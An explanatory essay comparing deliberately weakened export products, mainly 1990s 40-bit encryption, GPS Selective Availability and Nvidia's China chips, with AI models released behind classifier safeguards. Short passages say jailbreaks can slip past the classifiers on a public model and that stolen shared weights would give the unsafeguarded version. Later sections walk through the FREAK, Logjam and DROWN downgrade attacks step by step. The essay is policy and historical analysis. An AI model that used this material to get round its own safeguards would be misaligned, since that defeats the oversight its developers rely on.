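# Deliberately weakened export versions of technologies and what they suggest about AI models released with reduced capabilities

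## What is a deliberately degraded version, and how can its success be measured?

A deliberately degraded version of a technology is a weaker version that its maker produces for people who are not allowed to have the existing, stronger one. Three well-known cases come from the United States. In the 1990s American software companies sold foreign customers encryption with a secret key of only 40 bits, because export rules restricted longer keys. Until May 2000 the US military added an error, known as Selective Availability, to the public GPS signal. Since 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia has designed weaker variants of its AI chips, among them the A800 and the H20, for Chinese customers because it could not sell them the originals.

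AI models are now released in degraded versions too. According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two products share one underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, passes requests on certain dangerous subjects to an older model. Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

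### Refusals, cheaper tiers and delays

A deliberately degraded version is a product that someone has weakened on purpose to keep a better existing product (the full version) from certain people. A product that is merely old does not qualify. Under a US rule of January 2026, officials may license chips for China case by case if the chips fall below certain limits, including a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), places those limits at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia built the H200 for all its customers, so an H200 in China is an ageing full version rather than a degraded one.

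Before that rule, as Morgan Lewis notes, officials had presumed since 2022 that they would deny licences for such chips. Such a refusal to sell leaves the customer with nothing from this seller. A degraded version keeps the seller in that market and gives the customer less reason to find a substitute, meaning a product from another source that offers the withheld capability. However, the customer can use whatever capability remains for any purpose, including the one the government fears.

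A cheaper product tier can look identical from the outside. Deneckere and McAfee (1996), in *Damaged Goods*, pointed out that manufacturers sometimes damage part of their output to charge different customers different prices, and that this can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The standard example, described in University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), is a laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990. It ran at half the speed of the more expensive model and cost much less, and the only difference was a few extra chips that IBM had added to slow it down. McAfee later showed, in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, that selling a damaged version is profitable only if the damage removes a larger fraction of the product's value for some buyers than for others.

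IBM would have sold the fast printer to anybody with the money, whereas Nvidia can't sell a restricted chip at any price to a buyer who lacks a licence. The difference in motive also changes what counts as failure. A printer company can tolerate a few customers learning to speed up the cheap model, since it loses only those sales. A government that weakens a product for security reasons may be worried about only a few buyers, and if those buyers restore the full capability, it gains nothing from having weakened the product for everyone else.

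In a delayed launch, everybody eventually gets the same product. OpenAI delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as held back until it can meet the company's safety standards. A delay can also end in the release of a degraded version. Anthropic gave its first Mythos-class model to a handful of organisations in April 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version followed less than three months later. The public version had limits that did not apply to the early users.

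### Export controls and the line in the rule

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers most of these rules for products with both civilian and military uses. Export controls can also restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, the government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's two new models, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*; the company has since restored access.

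Officials usually worry about a use, such as designing weapons, but a rule has to describe a product in terms that an exporter can check, which for chips means numbers. According to Clarke's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*, the October 2022 rule covered chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A maker could therefore avoid the rule by lowering either figure. Nvidia lowered the data rate to 400 gigabytes per second and called the result the A800, which was otherwise much like the A100 it replaced.

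Buyers pay for performance, so under any sharp threshold the most valuable legal product sits just below the limit, and a company that stops well short of it leaves room for a competitor. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, complained that Nvidia was cutting specifications to just below the limit. She conceded that export controls had traditionally worked this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). She wanted government engineers to tell companies which uses the rule was meant to deny. PC Gamer's *US gov fires a warning shot at Nvidia* quotes her threat to anyone who redesigned a chip to get around the limit: "I'm going to control it the very next day."

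Her department had already changed the export limits two months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the data-rate test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. From then on, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance limit or the new density limit. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing* explains that without the density test, a customer could buy a larger number of small chips and combine them to match a forbidden one. The bureau also required notice of exports just below the new limits, which suggests that it expected more products in that range.

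A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but it also has drawbacks. Some companies told the bureau that the 2022 rule was already so complicated that smaller firms would "over-comply" and stop legal trade. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, though it did simplify some of the calculations.

### Thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

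A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model. Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a hosted model stay on machines its provider controls, and users send the model requests over a network.

The large developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do as their models grow more dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. As of April 2025, OpenAI's framework had two levels. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and one at the Critical level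 could open unprecedented ones. The company must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had begun to revise these terms.

Developers can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar promise from Amazon not to deploy a model past a critical threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. A developer can therefore withhold the model, or weaken the public version until the remaining risk seems acceptable. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI chose the second option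 for Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and prepared it for release with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has moved away from requiring a pause. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In its notes on the April 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it.

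These thresholds work differently from the limit in an export rule. Nvidia had to build a chip that measured below the limit, whereas an AI developer's model has already crossed the threshold and the question is whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety staff advises on that question and the company's leadership decides, so the company that wants to sell the model also judges whether it has been weakened enough. The frameworks also don't settle who should get the full version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that they set out what developers must do but contain little about who downstream may obtain the capability.

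### Where the limit sits

How long a weakening lasts depends heavily on which part of the product carries it.

| Place of the limit | Example | Who can undo it | Can the maker change it after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret | 40-bit encryption key | Anyone able to write or install software with a longer key | Only with new software; old copies keep the short key |
| A broadcast signal | Selective Availability | Only the operator, though users can correct for the error | Yes, for every receiver at once |
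| Hardware | Nvidia A800 | In practice no buyer, though buyers can add more chips | No |
| A service around the product | Safeguards on Fable 5 | The provider; a user can at most slip past | Yes, at any time, for all users or for some |
| The weights | A dangerous subject left out of the training material | Anyone who holds the weights and can retrain the model | Hosted: yes, by replacing the model. Open-weight: no |

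Clarke quotes Nvidia's statement to Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. Hardware limits appeal to regulators because no software update can restore the missing speed. But a government that later finds the limit too generous can only stop future shipments, not weaken the chips already sold. The GPS operators, by contrast, could remove the deliberate error from all satellites at once, and when they did, receivers already in use became more accurate without any modification. They could not, however, apply the error to one region and spare another.

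A service gives its provider the most control. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for restricted subjects. Anthropic can retune these classifiers, lift them for a trusted customer or shut off access to the model. The company also keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, argues that misuse of hosted models is a relatively low-stakes problem because a company can withdraw a model once it sees clear misuse, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse.

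The weakness of this arrangement is that the capability is still in the weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so anyone who stole them would have the full version without the classifier. A developer can lower that risk by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the weights, but then it must train a second model to offer trusted users a full version. If it publishes the weights, it can never recall them.

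### Four measures

Four measures make such different products comparable. The first three are lengths of time, counted from the release of the degraded version.

- Time to the first public workaround. A workaround is any method by which users of the degraded version regain some or all of the withheld capability. Secret workarounds may come earlier, and a partial one may be worth little.
- Time to a substitute. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning to the Bureau of Industry and Security that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap that the 2022 chip rule left.
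- Time to withdrawal, when the maker or the government ends the arrangement. It can end because the limit has become pointless, as when the military switched off the GPS error, or because the product was too good. Nvidia's H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.
- Harm to legitimate users, the people at whom nobody aimed the weakening. It has no single unit. It includes harmless requests that a classifier catches, legal trade that nervous exporters abandon, and damage that outlasts the rule: in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit export-grade keys, fifteen years after the United States had relaxed its limits.

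When a stranger cracks a 40-bit key, the person who relied on it loses a secret, so the crack counts as harm, not as a workaround. A workaround for weakened encryption is a way for the foreign user to get strong encryption.

The three times bear on each other in a simple way. For a given user, let *W* be the time until a workaround comes within that user's means, *S* the time until a substitute does, and *R* the time until the maker releases the full version. The limit holds that user back for whichever is shortest:

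*L* = min(*W*, *S*, *R*)

Suppose experts publish a workaround after 6 months, but it takes 24 months to become easy enough for a certain hostile group. A foreign substitute appears after 18 months, and the government lifts the rule after 60. The limit holds back the experts for 6 months and the group for 18, until the substitute appears. It would therefore still hold back the group it was aimed at for a year after newspapers called it broken. Anthropic reasons along these lines about Fable 5. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

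Delays of this size can be worth having. When asked why it had not given companies more notice of the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers and acquire key chipmaking equipment. However, while a degraded version can delay buyers if the alternative was free sale of the full version, it may have given them a head start if the alternative was a refusal to sell.

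The official lifetime of a degraded version, *R*, is 60 months in the example, but this is only an upper limit on the actual delay, *L*. The delay may even be zero, if the weakened product was good enough for the forbidden purpose from the day it went on sale. The bureau came close to admitting this about its first chip rule when it said, as quoted by Export Compliance Daily, that some chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". Selective Availability's official dates also don't match the period when it was effective. On the day the military switched it off, the US Coast Guard was already broadcasting corrections that let civilian ships fix their position to within one to three metres, which was more accurate than the undegraded public signal alone.

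## How did 40-bit export encryption work, and how long did it last?

From 1992, American companies could export 40-bit encryption with little difficulty. The government began to allow longer keys at the end of 1996 and dropped almost all its limits in January 2000. The limits mainly affected people who just used popular browsers and email programs. Foreign programmers who wanted strong encryption could use PGP, a free program released in 1991 that soon spread abroad.

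### Keys and exhaustive search

Encryption combines a message with a secret number, the key, to produce text that is unreadable without the key. A key of *n* bits, each 0 or 1, has 2^*n* possible values. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can try these values one by one until the text becomes readable, which cryptographers call an exhaustive search. This works even if the cipher has no flaws, so the key's length limits how secure the cipher can be.

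A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. Someone trying them one by one will find the right key, on average, after trying half of them. Each added bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified data, has a 56-bit key, so the search takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long. Encrypting with a longer key takes the legitimate user little or no extra time.

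### The 40-bit rule

Until 1996 the State Department controlled encryption as a munition, under the same regulations as weapons. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) traces this to the time when almost no one but soldiers and spies used encryption. Americans could send encrypted messages abroad but needed a licence to export encryption software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had used the regulations to block nearly all such exports, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992).

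On July 17, 1992, the Bush administration reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. As Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption*, the State Department would permit the export of mass-market programs that used RSA Data Security's RC2 or RC4 cipher with a short key. In practice, the limit was 40 bits, and officials reviewed such products within 7 or 15 days. Critics immediately told Garfinkel that 40 bits was too few and would give users a false sense of security.

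Makers of other ciphers had to negotiate with the NSA. Johnson (1997), in *Re: 40-bit rc2/4*, described how the agency limited the export edition of his program Quicrypt to a 32-bit key, though he "tried hard to get them to budge". He thought 32 bits of his cipher were roughly equivalent to 40 bits of RC4, because his took slightly longer to set up for each new key and the NSA had probably not built special hardware to search it. If he was right, the agency was limiting the work needed to read a message, and 40 bits was the key length that matched that limit for RC4. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also said in 1997 that the government had set the limit at what the NSA could crack. Johnson estimated that encryption at this level kept a secret for about three hours, or three minutes against a well-funded spy agency.

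### How Netscape cut the key

Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s, developed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) to protect traffic between a browser and a website. *The SSL Protocol* (Hickman, 1995) specifies how it works.

1. The browser sent the server a list of the ciphers it could use. The server replied with those it also supported, and with its public key. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the result.
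2. The browser chose a random 128-bit master key.
3. A full-strength browser encrypted all 128 bits with the server's public key. An export browser encrypted only 40 of them and sent the other 88 without any encryption.
4. Both sides put the 128 bits back together, mixed in some other values from the opening messages and derived the keys for the session.

An eavesdropper could read 88 bits of the key in the intercepted traffic, so only 40 remained to be found. RC4 still ran with a 128-bit key, so Netscape didn't have to design a weaker cipher. Sending the 88 bits unencrypted also helped users a little, because those bits changed with each session and an attacker couldn't compute the results for all trillion 40-bit keys once and use the same table against every session.

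A browser and a server could only use a cipher that both supported. A person with the full American browser therefore got 40-bit encryption when connecting to a server that had only the export ciphers.

The RSA public key was also short. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Mozilla's *Export Client SSL Connection Details*, a worked example of an export session under a later version of SSL, uses a 512-bit number. A 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than an RC4 key of the same length, because factoring a number is far quicker than trying every possible key. A server used the same RSA key for many sessions, so anyone who factored it could read all of them, whereas a search for a 40-bit key opened only one.

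### The public breaks

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney recorded an export-grade Netscape session and posted it on the internet as a challenge. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, found the key in August. The search took eight days on 112 workstations, according to *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*. He had tried slightly more than half the keys. Newspapers around the world reported his success, but Adam Back, David Byers and Eric Young had found the same key about two hours earlier. They had started at the wrong end of the range and found the key near the end of their search.

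Netscape responded that Doligez had read one message at a cost of about $10,000 in computing time, and that the next would take eight more days. Doligez disputed the cost and thought 40 to 50 good PCs could have done the job. He said that anyone who understood the technical details had known such a break was possible. Before the end of August, volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet broke a second challenge in less than 32 hours.

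Another attack, with a lower claimed cost, followed before the end of the year. *Netscape 40-bit cracking* (Weld Pond, 1995) relayed a magazine report that the company Integrated Computing Engines had broken Netscape's encryption with a single $83,000 computer. A student, Andrew Twyman, carried out the attack, at a claimed cost of $584 per session. The company had a commercial interest in a low figure, and it is unclear how the $584 compares with Netscape's figure of $10,000.

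RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to the first person to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) describes how Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, did it without special hardware. He used about 250 idle university machines to test 100 billion keys an hour. He found the key in just under three and a half hours, and the decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He was a little lucky, because he had to test only about a third of the possible keys.

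In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) announced that it had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. Officials had claimed that breaking a DES message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers several months. The previous record was 39 days, set by tens of thousands of computers working together. The machine was an ordinary PC connected to custom chips, which had more than 37,000 search units, according to Rambus. Each unit discarded most of the wrong keys, and the PC checked the few that remained. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, pointed out that nobody can hide a search involving thousands of volunteers, so a spy or thief couldn't use one against a real secret. But a privately owned machine such as EFF's can be used in secret. EFF's *Cracking DES* records that in January 1999 the machine and nearly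 100,000 PCs together found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

The following table shows how long a search through every key would take at Goldberg's and EFF's speeds. The average search takes half as long. The times assume that testing a key takes equally long for every cipher, which is only roughly true, and EFF's chips could test only DES keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Goldberg's network, 1997 (100 billion an hour) | EFF's machine, 1998 (88 billion a second) |
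|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 11 hours | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 82 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 21,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^23 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

None of these breaks gave a foreign user better encryption. They did make it harder for American companies to sell the export editions.

### The Lotus Notes compromise

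Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, sold Notes, a program companies used to exchange email and documents. By the end of 1995, its foreign customers had lost confidence in 40-bit keys. Ray Ozzie, who led the development of Notes, said the company was "desperate enough to try to negotiate a short-term, pragmatic solution", according to IEEE's *IBM to provide Lotus Notes Encryption Key to U.S. Government* (1996). The result was an international edition with 64-bit keys, and the US government could read 24 bits of each key.

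*Re: Lotus Notes* (Kaufman, 1996) contains Lotus's technical description of the export edition. For each document or message, the program chose a random 64-bit key, encrypted 24 of its bits with a public key supplied by the US government, and attached the result to the data as a "workfactor reduction field". The government could decrypt this field with its private key and search for the other 40 bits. Everybody else had to search for all 64, which takes 2^24 (about 16.8 million) times as long. The North American edition also used 64-bit keys, but without the field. Lotus would have liked longer keys in that edition too, but the encryption software it had licensed from another company didn't support them.

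To stop users from deleting the field before sending a document, the receiving copy of Notes checked it. That copy had the whole 64-bit key, so it could encrypt the same 24 bits again with the government's public key and compare the result with the field. If the two differed, it did not open the document. A user who wanted to evade the check would have had to modify the program at both ends. The receiving copy also needed the random padding that the sender had added to the 24 bits before encrypting them, so the sender had to supply it secretly. An outsider who learned the padding could have found the 24 bits by trying all 2^24 values and then the other 40 bits by trying all 2^40, which is hardly more work than breaking a 40-bit key.

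Lotus's export edition came closer than any other to weakening encryption only for the agency that wanted to read users' messages. It also created a new danger, since anyone who stole the government's private key would have reduced every foreign customer's protection to 40 bits. Clinton Brooks, an NSA official, hoped Lotus's idea would encourage other companies to make similar offers, according to Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* (1996). In the same article, Stewart Baker, formerly of the NSA, warned that customers might reject the product because of the US government's involvement. Lotus continued to oppose the export rules. When Ozzie presented the scheme, he called for "widespread use of strong, high-grade cryptography", as quoted in *Ozzie on Notes Crater* (1996).

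### Foreign products, printed code and add-ons

Foreign substitutes appeared almost as soon as the export browser did. By August 1995, an Australian implementation of SSL with full-length keys was available, and the British company MarketNet had a web server with 128-bit encryption. Other Western governments did little to stop such products. During the Cold War, they had coordinated their export controls through COCOM, whose members exempted mass-market and public-domain software, according to the New Zealand company Digital Data Security. The United States continued to control encryption software of this kind. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 500 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, in nearly 70 countries. They judged these products comparable in quality to American ones.

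Phil Zimmermann, the author of PGP, released it only on American sites, but foreigners soon had copies. The Justice Department investigated him for three years for a possible export violation. The law treated printed code differently. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk containing its text. He could export the book freely but not the disk, although both contained the same source code. PGP's supporters therefore printed the program's source code as a book, shipped it abroad legally and scanned the pages back into a computer there. EFF published the design of its DES machine only on paper for the same reason, and Belgian researchers scanned the code, as COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* describes.

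Fortify, a free program from Australia, let users upgrade the export edition of Netscape to 128-bit keys. The patch worked because the browser already contained the strong cipher. The government had been more lenient with financial services, and companies wanted a single export browser that could switch to strong encryption when it connected to, for example, an approved bank. In September 1997 Netscape applied for a patent on a method by Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal in which the connection begins with weak encryption and a second handshake replaces it with strong encryption.

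### Americans with the weak edition

The limit applied only to exports, so American companies could sell encryption with any key length at home. But a company that sold a stronger edition at home and a 40-bit edition abroad had to develop, test and support both, and make sure they worked together. Large companies such as Lotus and Netscape could afford this. Kehl and colleagues point out that many others found it too costly and sold the export edition to everybody. Goldberg complained in 1997 that the rules often weakened security for domestic users too. The number of Americans who used 40-bit encryption for this reason is unknown.

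The NSA may not have minded, since it could see from every export licence application what the industry was developing, and could steer companies towards the ciphers it preferred by approving those more readily.

### From 40 bits to no limit

The government first offered to allow longer keys in exchange for access to encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. After that plan failed, officials promoted "key recovery", in which a third party would hold the keys and give them to the police when the law required it. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export stronger encryption as part of this plan. An executive order in November moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. From December 30, 1996,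 companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to building key recovery. Bao (2014) recalls in *On 40-bit encryption* that companies had until the end of 1998 to support key recovery.

Foreign governments declined to adopt key recovery, and a group of leading cryptographers concluded that it would make systems less secure and more expensive. In September 1998 the US government dropped it as a condition for 56-bit exports. According to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*, companies could then sell 56-bit products almost everywhere after a single technical review, but not to seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism. The same change raised the limit for RSA keys to 1,024 bits. The 56-bit limit was already obsolete, because EFF had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier.

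Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. He argued that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and that the government can't require people to get permission before they speak. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999, but later withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. Karn made a similar argument about his floppy disk, but a judge dismissed his case in 1996.

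On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would remove nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption, whatever the key length. The rules that followed in January 2000 allowed exports to individuals, companies and other non-government users, and made it much easier to publish encryption source code. They still banned exports to sanctioned countries and restricted sales to foreign governments and militaries.

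### Why the government gave up

Four explanations compete, and all four pressures were at work in 1999.

The software industry said the rules were costing it a fortune. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that American companies would lose between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate was, and nobody can check it against sales that never happened. The political effect is clearer, since a bill to abolish most of the controls, the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, eventually had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a clear majority. Murray (2014), in *On 40-bit encryption*, also recalls the damage to American business as one reason the rules changed, and mentions the trouble of maintaining several versions.

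The industry's complaint was much more persuasive because hundreds of foreign suppliers also sold strong encryption. The export limits sacrificed sales and, in many cases, still didn't prevent the use of strong encryption. Without foreign suppliers, the government could have replied that security justified the lost sales.

The court cases probably mattered less for ordinary products. Bernstein's case concerned the right to publish source code, whereas Netscape's browser was a finished program. A final victory for Bernstein would still have opened a large loophole, since anyone could have published a strong cipher's source code for foreigners to compile. The special treatment of source code in the 2000 rules suggests the government was worried about this.

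The public breaks are the weakest explanation for when the government raised the limit. It didn't do so until 16 months after the first break of a Netscape session, and then only in exchange for key recovery. The 56-bit rule had already been in force for a month when Goldberg carried out his attack. Officials may even have wanted export keys to be breakable, since the NSA wanted to read foreign messages. But the breaks did change the market, because customers could no longer believe that an export edition protected them from everyone except the US government. That made the industry's claims of lost sales more plausible and the policy harder to defend.

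Industry and its allies in Congress therefore most likely forced the change, and their best argument was probably the availability of encryption from foreign suppliers. The Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies did not want the change, so it was probably a political defeat for them rather than a change in their view of the threat.

### Whether the rules delayed strong encryption

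An outside institute could hardly have detected whether the export rules helped national security, because the NSA doesn't publish which messages it managed to read. The Economic Strategy Institute's finding of "no discernible impact on national security" is therefore weak evidence for opponents' conclusion that the rules had achieved nothing.

Lotus also opposed the rules, but its 1996 description of Notes conceded that by one important measure export controls "have been a success", because no encryption system had spread to users worldwide and most communication still travelled unencrypted. The rules were not the only reason for this. Many people had no interest in encryption, and PGP took some effort to use even where it was freely available.

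Alan Davidson, a lawyer who campaigned against the controls, told Congress that criminals and rogue governments already had the strongest encryption while law-abiding people still lacked it in mass-market products. He meant this as a criticism, but his second point is also the best argument that the rules worked. Most people never change their software's default settings. An export browser gave them 40-bit encryption, and few would have looked for Fortify or an Australian alternative.

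In the formula *L* = min(*W*, *S*, *R*), a skilled foreign user faced almost no delay because *S* was close to zero. For an ordinary user who never installed other software, neither the workaround nor the substitute was available in practice, so *L* equaled *R*, about five years from Netscape's first export browsers to the repeal. This long delay was useful to an agency that collected large amounts of ordinary foreign traffic, including messages from companies and officials who were careless about security. The restriction was much less useful against a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service that chose its encryption deliberately.

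## What harm did export encryption do after the rules were lifted?

From January 2000, American companies could sell strong encryption to almost anyone abroad, but much of the world's software still contained the old export modes. In 2015 and 2016, researchers showed that attackers could use these modes to read traffic even when the browser and the server both supported strong encryption. In Europe, export controls resulted in two ciphers, GEA-1 for mobile data and TEA1 for police and industrial radio, with much weaker keys than their users were led to believe. The public did not get a full account of either weakness for more than twenty years.

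### Why the export modes survived

Transport Layer Security (TLS) replaced Netscape's SSL as the protocol that protects web traffic. Its first version still included export modes to comply with American rules. Developers were supposed to stop using them with the second version. However, *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that common TLS software kept obsolete modes so that it could still connect to older programs.

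Leaving export encryption enabled on a server looked harmless because a browser and a server are supposed to choose the strongest cipher they both support. The server should therefore use export encryption only with a browser that has nothing better. An operator who removed it would have seen no benefit and might have locked out a few visitors with very old browsers.

By 2015 the main browsers no longer offered export encryption, but several of the shared software libraries they relied on to handle TLS still contained code for export connections.

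### FREAK

In an ordinary RSA connection, as in Netscape's SSL, the browser encrypts a secret with the public key in the server's certificate. The export rules limited RSA keys used for encryption to 512 bits. A server with a longer key therefore sent export browsers a second, temporary 512-bit key, signed with the longer one.

FREAK ("factoring RSA export keys") is a downgrade attack, in which an attacker makes two parties use weak encryption even though both support stronger encryption. The attacker must control some part of the network between them, such as a wireless access point.

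1. The browser asks for an ordinary RSA connection. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the server for an export connection instead.
2. The server sends its 512-bit key with a valid signature. The signature also covers random numbers that the browser and the server chose for this connection, so the attacker passes those on unchanged.
3. The attacker forwards the 512-bit key to the browser. A browser that asked for ordinary RSA should reject it, but many accepted it and used it in place of the long key in the certificate.
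4. The browser encrypts its secret with the 512-bit key. The attacker, who has already factored this key, decrypts the secret and derives the session keys.
5. Each side finishes by checking a summary of all the messages in the exchange, which would normally expose the tampering. But the session keys protect this summary, so the attacker can forge it.

The browser then shows a secure connection to the right website, while the attacker reads and answers everything the user sends.

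Factoring a 512-bit key took hours, too long to do while a browser was connecting. But because new RSA keys take a lot of computation to generate, many servers made one temporary key when they started and reused it until they restarted, typically days later. An attacker could fetch that key, factor it once and use it against every vulnerable visitor until the server restarted. Nadia Heninger, a cryptographer who worked with the flaw's discoverers, factored the keys of several prominent sites within hours on computers rented from Amazon.

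In internet-wide scans, more than 25% of HTTPS servers (those offering encrypted web pages) still supported RSA export keys. Safari, Internet Explorer, the Android browser and some versions of Chrome were vulnerable. A visit to one of these servers was at risk only if the browser was vulnerable and an attacker could intercept and alter the traffic. Browser makers could protect their users from the attack with an update, even if the servers never changed.

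### Logjam and DROWN

Logjam, also from 2015, exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol rather than a programming mistake. It attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties use a large prime number to agree on a secret over a public channel. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that an attacker could downgrade such a connection to export-grade Diffie-Hellman, which uses a 512-bit prime. The attack worked because TLS did not clearly separate the export form of the exchange from the ordinary one, and most browsers accepted short primes.

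Many servers also used the same few primes. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part in advance, once for each prime, and then break individual connections in real time. Adrian and colleagues did this work for the most common 512-bit prime and could then attack 80% of the servers that supported export Diffie-Hellman. Because the 80% covers only those servers, it does not mean that Logjam threatened more of the web than FREAK did.

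The DROWN attack, published in 2016, affected people whose browsers had no export code. It used SSL version 2, a protocol Netscape released in 1995. Operators had moved to TLS long before, but many had never removed the old protocol from their servers (Ruhr University Bochum, 2016).

The attacker records about 1,000 ordinary TLS connections to decrypt one of them. Each contains a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. The attacker alters one of these encrypted secrets to resemble the opening of an SSL version 2 connection and sends it to the server twice. If the altered message decrypts to something in the right format, the server uses the key inside it both times. Otherwise, the server generates a new random key each time. Since export keys have only 40 unknown bits, the attacker can find both keys by trying every possibility, then check whether they match. Each comparison reveals a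 little about the original secret, and after thousands of such queries the attacker can decrypt the recorded connection.

In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) did this in under 8 hours for $440 on rented computers. They had to test about 2^50 keys, as many as in a thousand complete searches for a 40-bit key, so each search cost less than 50 cents, compared with the $584 claimed in 1995. The low price depended on graphics processors and carefully written software. In his conference slides, Aviram (2016) estimated that a simple program on ordinary processors would have taken 114 days and cost $21,000.

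About 33% of all HTTPS servers, some 11.5 million machines, were vulnerable to the DROWN attack. Among servers with certificates that browsers trusted, 22% were vulnerable. Many of these web servers did not support SSL version 2 themselves, but their operators had used the same RSA key on another machine, such as an email server, that still did. Browser makers could not prevent the attack because the victim's browser behaved correctly throughout, so only the server operators could fix the problem.

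### GEA-1

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt GPRS, the service that gave many people their first internet connection on a mobile phone. ETSI required that the cipher be "generally exportable" under the restrictions then in force, and its evaluators concluded that it met this requirement and still gave adequate protection against eavesdropping. GEA-1 takes a 64-bit key, but *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez et al., 2021) showed that it provides only 40-bit security.

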